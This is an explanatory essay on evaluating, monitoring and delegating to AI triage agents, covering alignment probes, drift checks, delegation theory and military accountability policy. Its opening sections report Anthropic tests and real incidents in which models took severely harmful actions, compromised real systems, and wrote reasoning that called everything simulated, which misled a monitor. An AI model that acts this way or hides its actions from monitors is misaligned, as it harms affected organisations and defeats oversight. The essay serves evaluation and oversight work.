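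New simulations cannot fully settle whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in the field. In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one. Anthropic had missed the problem before release because it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps remain.

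### Signs of drift after release

Someone therefore has to keep watching the agent once it is in use. Waiting for complaints would be risky, because two of the organisations in the Claude incidents had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 records. It did not find a fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

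An agent's explanations can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But the internal research model's reasoning revealed the incident, because the model had written about the harm it had caused. It is therefore worth checking the actions both with and without the explanation.

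A team can check whether a triage agent has changed by giving it 40 new probes each month and after every software update. For the example medic's profile used earlier, chance would produce a difference of more than about 0.05 bits between two such sets only one time in twenty, so a larger difference is a reason to investigate.

The situation can also change while the agent stays the same. If testers assumed that the helicopter arrives in time 70 percent of the time, but it did so only 40 percent of the time in the past month, the old results are a poor guide. Another warning sign is a growing share of casualties with injuries that never appeared in the tests. An average outcome may not reveal such changes, as happened before Waymo's freeway suspension.

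People's reliance on an agent also changes as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Over the same range, the share of turns in which people interrupted the agent rose from about 5 to 9 percent.

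Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but these users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the figures may make any one person's trust appear to have grown more than it did. Programmers can test the agent's work before they use it. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving every step to be slower where checking a decision takes as much expertise as making it, as it does in triage.

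Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests, and someone who approves them all without reading would approve 100 percent.

Anthropic measured attention directly by having a research firm insert one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6 percent of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

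Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, which is again a problem of psychological fidelity. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low at the beginning and the end.

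When an agent doesn't need a commander's approval for each decision, approval rates can't show whether he has stopped paying attention to it. Better signs are whether he delegates new kinds of cases to it without fresh testing, how often he reads its logs and whether he ever takes a decision back from it. His staff could also occasionally plant a made-up decision in the logs, such as blood given to a soldier with a sprained ankle, and see whether he notices.

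## Deciding whether trust is deserved and how much to delegate

An agent could pass every test described so far and still not deserve the commander's trust. Suppose it matches his chosen medic closely, other medics prefer it to the unaligned version, and it decides in the field as it did in the simulator. If the chosen medic gives up too early on burned patients, the agent probably will too.

### The objection from resemblance

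The main objection to basing trust on alignment is that people may trust an agent simply because it resembles them. Resemblance doesn't show that the agent is competent or has good values. A careless medic would find a careless agent well aligned, and her trust in it would count as a success in the delegation studies, because the alignment score doesn't depend on whether she decides well.

DARPA says it aims for AI that people are willing to trust and would not be foolish to trust. The delegation studies provide evidence about whether people are willing to trust AI, which is a separate question from whether they would be foolish to do so.

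Testers can in principle check competence separately, using questions with agreed answers, but someone has to run those tests. DARPA (2025) told small companies that it wanted research on decisions where experts disagree, not on training AI to be competent where the right answer is clear. McVay and colleagues likewise describe the program's aim as "AI beyond competence". The 85 percent preference for aligned agents that they report therefore doesn't show that those agents can recognise a slipped tourniquet.

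A better reply is that a hospital commander who is accountable for every triage decision has good reason to want those decisions made his way, whether or not he likes agents that resemble him. He does much the same when he gives human staff standing orders. If experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, the decision has to rest on someone's judgement, and the commander's superiors can at least ask him to defend his own.

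This reply supports matching the person who is accountable, not whoever is using the agent. It is also limited, because a commander can delegate only the authority he has. If he is not allowed to order a nurse to do something, he is not allowed to have an agent do it either.

### Blame, unit and the patient

That limit applies to merit and affiliation, two of the four attributes in the 2026 evaluation. An agent that matches a medic on these attributes may give a patient lower priority because the patient caused the accident or belongs to another unit.

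Suppose two soldiers have identical wounds, and a medic gives the blood to the one from her own unit 80 percent of the time. An agent that copies her has a divergence of 0 from her answers, while one that ignores units and picks each soldier half the time has a divergence of 0.073 bits. The alignment score therefore ranks the biased agent above the impartial one.

Neither reply to the objection helps with the biased agent. It may read every monitor correctly, so a test of competence wouldn't expose the bias. The commander can't authorise the bias either, because the First Geneva Convention lets only urgent medical reasons determine the order of treatment, and the World Medical Association's rule about clinical need binds doctors no matter who commands them.

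The trust experiments also leave out the patient. Trust is defined throughout as a willingness to be vulnerable, but the person who delegates triage is usually not the patient. A soldier from another unit has no say in whose profile the agent follows, and he could reasonably object to a profile that counts his unit against him.

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on what the public would accept, using a 2023 survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. People were less willing to let AI act as a doctor than as a companion, mental-health adviser or children's teacher. The survey asked about diagnosis, not triage, and today's models are far better than those available in 2023. But in every role, the strongest predictor of willingness was how much people trusted online information in general. Patients' trust, like medics' trust, can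 therefore depend on things that have little to do with how good the agent is.

McVay and colleagues suggest that a future agent could advocate for a patient's priorities in medical decisions. That could help a doctor choose between two treatments for one patient. It wouldn't settle which of two soldiers gets the blood, since both presumably want it.

Researchers still have good reason to measure merit and affiliation. A commander should want to know if his medics favour their own unit without noticing. The same probes can also test an agent's impartiality. The tester swaps the two soldiers' units, or which of them was to blame, but keeps their wounds the same, and the agent fails if its choice changes.

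Personal safety raises a different problem because software can't be wounded. An agent that copies a medic's attitude to danger applies it to whoever carries out its decisions, and her willingness to risk her own life doesn't entitle the agent to risk a colleague's. Value of life and search or stay are better candidates for matching, because medics on either side can defend their choice by how it affects patients.

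### Values, accuracy and reach

After ruling out blame and unit, the commander will still find agents whose values differ somewhat from his, and he has to decide how much difference to accept. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, 2026) offers a framework for this decision. In this framework, delegation depends on how closely the agent's values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the actions open to it and the problems it will meet as a result. People already accept imperfect matches. For example, they let financial advisers invest for them despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more.

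The framework distinguishes delegating every kind of problem to an agent from delegating only one kind. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the first is extremely demanding. For every pair of actions, if the commander would prefer one after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too.

The proof works by building a problem around any remaining disagreement. Suppose that, given everything the agent believes, the commander would treat the abdominal wound and the agent would treat the leg wound. "Any problem whatever" includes one that offers only those two actions and where the choice matters only in those circumstances. Delegating that problem gives a worse result by the commander's standards, so he shouldn't have agreed to delegate everything. The same argument applies to every other disagreement, however small.

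The theorem assumes that both parties consistently maximise expected value, which people and language models often fail to do. Herrmann and colleagues argue that less orderly and less transparent agents make the problem harder.

Delegating only a narrow set of decisions can exclude those in which a disagreement would do harm. In an example from the same paper, a woman may be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50 percent likely. Her adviser's estimate will be either 60 or 40 percent, and she knows he is so underconfident that rain is certain if his estimate is 60 and impossible if it is 40. If his estimate is 60 and the ticket costs 90 cents, he will turn it down, although she would buy it if she knew his estimate. She should still let him decide, because at any price his choices earn her at least as much on average as her own would.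 At 90 cents she wouldn't have bought the ticket by herself either, and at 50 cents his choices earn her 25 cents on average, while her own would earn nothing.

Herrmann and colleagues propose scoring deciders with different reach by their losses from wrong choices minus their gains from right ones, where lower is better. As defined in the main text, this score can favour the worse decider. For example, a bet that wins 3 or loses 5 with equal probability loses 1 on average. Accepting it scores 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. Refusing it scores 1.5, because the missed win counts as a loss but the avoided loss doesn't count as a gain. The score therefore favours the decider who accepts the bet. Comparing average results directly is safer.

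### When the less aligned agent is the better choice

In the example with the two bags of blood, a commander who wants the most survivors on average treats the abdominal wound if the chance that the helicopter arrives in time, *p*, is above 0.5. Treating it gives an average of 0.6*p* + 0.6 survivors, compared with 0.9 otherwise. Suppose he can choose between two agents with equal medical skill.

Agent A has exactly the same aim as he does, but its only information about the helicopter is that it arrives in time in 60 percent of cases. Agent A always treats the abdominal wound and saves 0.96 lives on average.

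Agent B is more cautious than the commander, because it counts the loss of both men as one extra death. If the men's chances are independent, it treats the abdominal wound only when *p* is above 0.71. But B also receives the helicopter's flight data, which put *p* at 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. It treats the abdominal wound when *p* is 0.9, saving 1.14 lives on average, and the leg wound when *p* is 0.3, saving 0.90. Its overall average is 1.02 lives, which means six more survivors than with A in every hundred such cases. The commander should choose B, although A's values are closer to his.

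B does better because it makes the choices the commander would have made with the same data. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) proves a general version of this for decisions with two options and two possible states of the world. Xu considers an organisation that uses an algorithm and must decide when to hand a case to a person, such as a social worker assessing a report of child abuse. The mathematics is the same when the better-informed party is software.

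Xu calls the range of estimates in which the commander and B would choose differently a "disagreement interval". Here it runs from 0.5 to 0.71. Delegation is worthwhile only if B's information moves its estimate from one side of that interval to the other. Flight data that gave either 0.65 or 0.55 would not be informative enough, because B would treat the leg wound every time and save 0.90 lives on average, fewer than A.

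Better information can even make a misaligned agent perform worse. Suppose the helicopter arrives in time in 80 percent of cases. Without flight data, B treats the abdominal wound, as the commander would, and saves 1.08 lives on average. If B gets data that put *p*, the chance of the helicopter arriving in time, at 0.95 half the time and 0.65 the other half, it switches to the leg wound when *p* is 0.65, and its average falls to about 1.04.

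The commander also can't be certain that B works as its developers describe. In the original example, suppose there is some chance that a hidden fault makes B withhold the blood from both men, which would save only 0.6 lives on average. B is still the better choice as long as that chance is below about 14 percent.

### How a wider range of actions reverses the choice

Now suppose either agent can also order two bags of blood from a neighbouring post. Both wounded men would then get enough blood, and the average number of survivors at the agent's own post would rise to 1.26. But at the neighbouring post, an average of 0.5 people would die for lack of blood.

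Suppose B counts only lives at its own post. This flaw made no difference while B could divide only its own blood. Once B can order more from the other post, it does so every time, and the overall result is 1.26 − 0.5 = 0.76. Agent A, which counts everyone, leaves the other post's blood alone.

| Average lives saved | Agent A: aligned, no flight data | Agent B: less aligned, has flight data |
|---|---|---|
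| Can divide only its own blood | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Can also order the other post's blood | 0.96 | 0.76 |

If the neighbouring post has no casualties, ordering its blood harms no one, and both agents save 1.26 lives. Giving B the wider power is worthwhile if the neighbouring post would lose fewer than 0.24 lives on average.

The best arrangement in the table is the less aligned agent with the narrower power. Before trying to align an agent more closely, a commander should check whether he can take away the actions in which the disagreement matters. Tests at B's own post would not have revealed its indifference to other posts, so an agent's values should be tested again whenever it is given a new power.

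### Putting the delegation in writing

The tester should keep evidence about competence, values and limits separate, because a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. To test competence, the tester uses cases with agreed answers. If an agent handles 299 representative cases without a serious error, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious errors is below 1 percent. To test values, the tester compares the agent's answers to probes with those of the accountable person, then changes who would be blamed and which unit is involved to check that neither affects the agent's answers.

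To test whether an agent stays within its limits, the tester gives it a tempting reason to exceed its authority, such as a soldier who will die unless the agent stops a transfusion that a medic has started. The tester then checks whether the agent tries to stop it and, if so, whether separate software blocks the attempt. Both are worth testing because, in Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the rules lost much of its effect within a few steps.

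The commander can then write an order that covers only what the evidence covers. An invented example might read:

> The agent may divide Post 3's whole blood among the casualties there. It may not order blood from elsewhere, stop a transfusion a medic has started, or consider a casualty's blame or unit. If it reaches no decision within two minutes, the senior medic decides. Colonel Hart is accountable for its decisions and reads its log every morning. This order lapses after seven days, after any software update, or when Colonel Hart gives up command.

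The final condition is easy to overlook. The agent follows Colonel Hart's preferences because he is responsible for the results, and his successor may have different preferences.

DARPA expects a commander to be held responsible for the agent's decisions. This is fair only if the commander has seen the evidence, set the agent's scope and kept the power to take the decision back. If the developers hid a known fault, they should answer for it.

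Accountability is harder to assign when soldiers with little medical training use an agent that follows a group of experts. In its 2022 call, DARPA doesn't name anyone who would be accountable for that agent. The soldiers can't judge it, and the experts only answered questions. The officer who approves it for use across the force is probably the best person to hold accountable. DARPA also notes that car insurance may lessen the consequences of a mismatch between a driver and a self-driving car, and that the military has no equivalent for difficult decisions. This makes it more important to name someone beforehand.

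The order should also state what would end the delegation early. Otherwise the commander may withdraw it just because patients died one night, though sound triage decisions often end in a death. The delegation should end at once if, for example, the agent tries to act outside its scope or changes its choice when the tester swaps two soldiers' units. Signs of drift, such as a shift in the agent's answers to the monthly probes, should lead to a pause and new tests.

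Withdrawing delegation from an agent works only if someone can take over. A senior medic who hasn't sorted casualties for six months may do worse than the agent she replaces, so she needs regular practice while the agent is in use.

### Certification and military policy

DARPA wanted to standardize part of this procedure. Its 2022 call asked one team to develop a certification model for triage agents, to help determine who would benefit from them and when adopting them is appropriate. The model had to include ways of measuring each requirement, such as a test and a metric for performance. DARPA also hoped that service members would someday fine-tune an agent by answering probes in the field, as the last step before accepting it.

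That last step complicates certification, because the agent that enters service differs slightly from the one the certifiers tested. Fine-tuning may affect more than values. For example, an agent with an extreme target for saving the most lives might start to ignore a critical patient's vital signs. Certifiers could approve a range of targets instead of a single agent, test competence at the extremes of that range, and have the software reject any target outside it. The only permitted setting for merit and affiliation would be to disregard them.

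The closest existing US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive governs weapons, so its review process doesn't cover a triage agent, even though the agent's decisions can lead to deaths.

The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is less restrictive than many people assume. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the version in force before 2023 neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and relied mainly on senior review. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice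 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Two separate approvals would also suit triage, since using an agent requires much stronger evidence than building one. The waiver is harder to copy. A shortage of medics during heavy fighting is the sort of urgent need that would tempt a commander to skip the tests, and it is also when the agent would meet the most unfamiliar cases. A safer waiver would shorten the approval process but keep the limits on what the agent may do.

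CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to cover the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

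The memorandum applies to more than weapons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that AI systems in national security use must be robust, steerable and controllable, and preserve clear lines of accountability in the chain of command. An aligned triage agent is steerable by design, since changing its target changes how it decides. But this makes accountability easier to lose. If during the night a deputy raises the target for saving the most lives and a critical patient goes without blood, the commander will answer for a preference that wasn't his. The agent's log should record who changed each target and when, and only the accountable officer should be able to approve a change.
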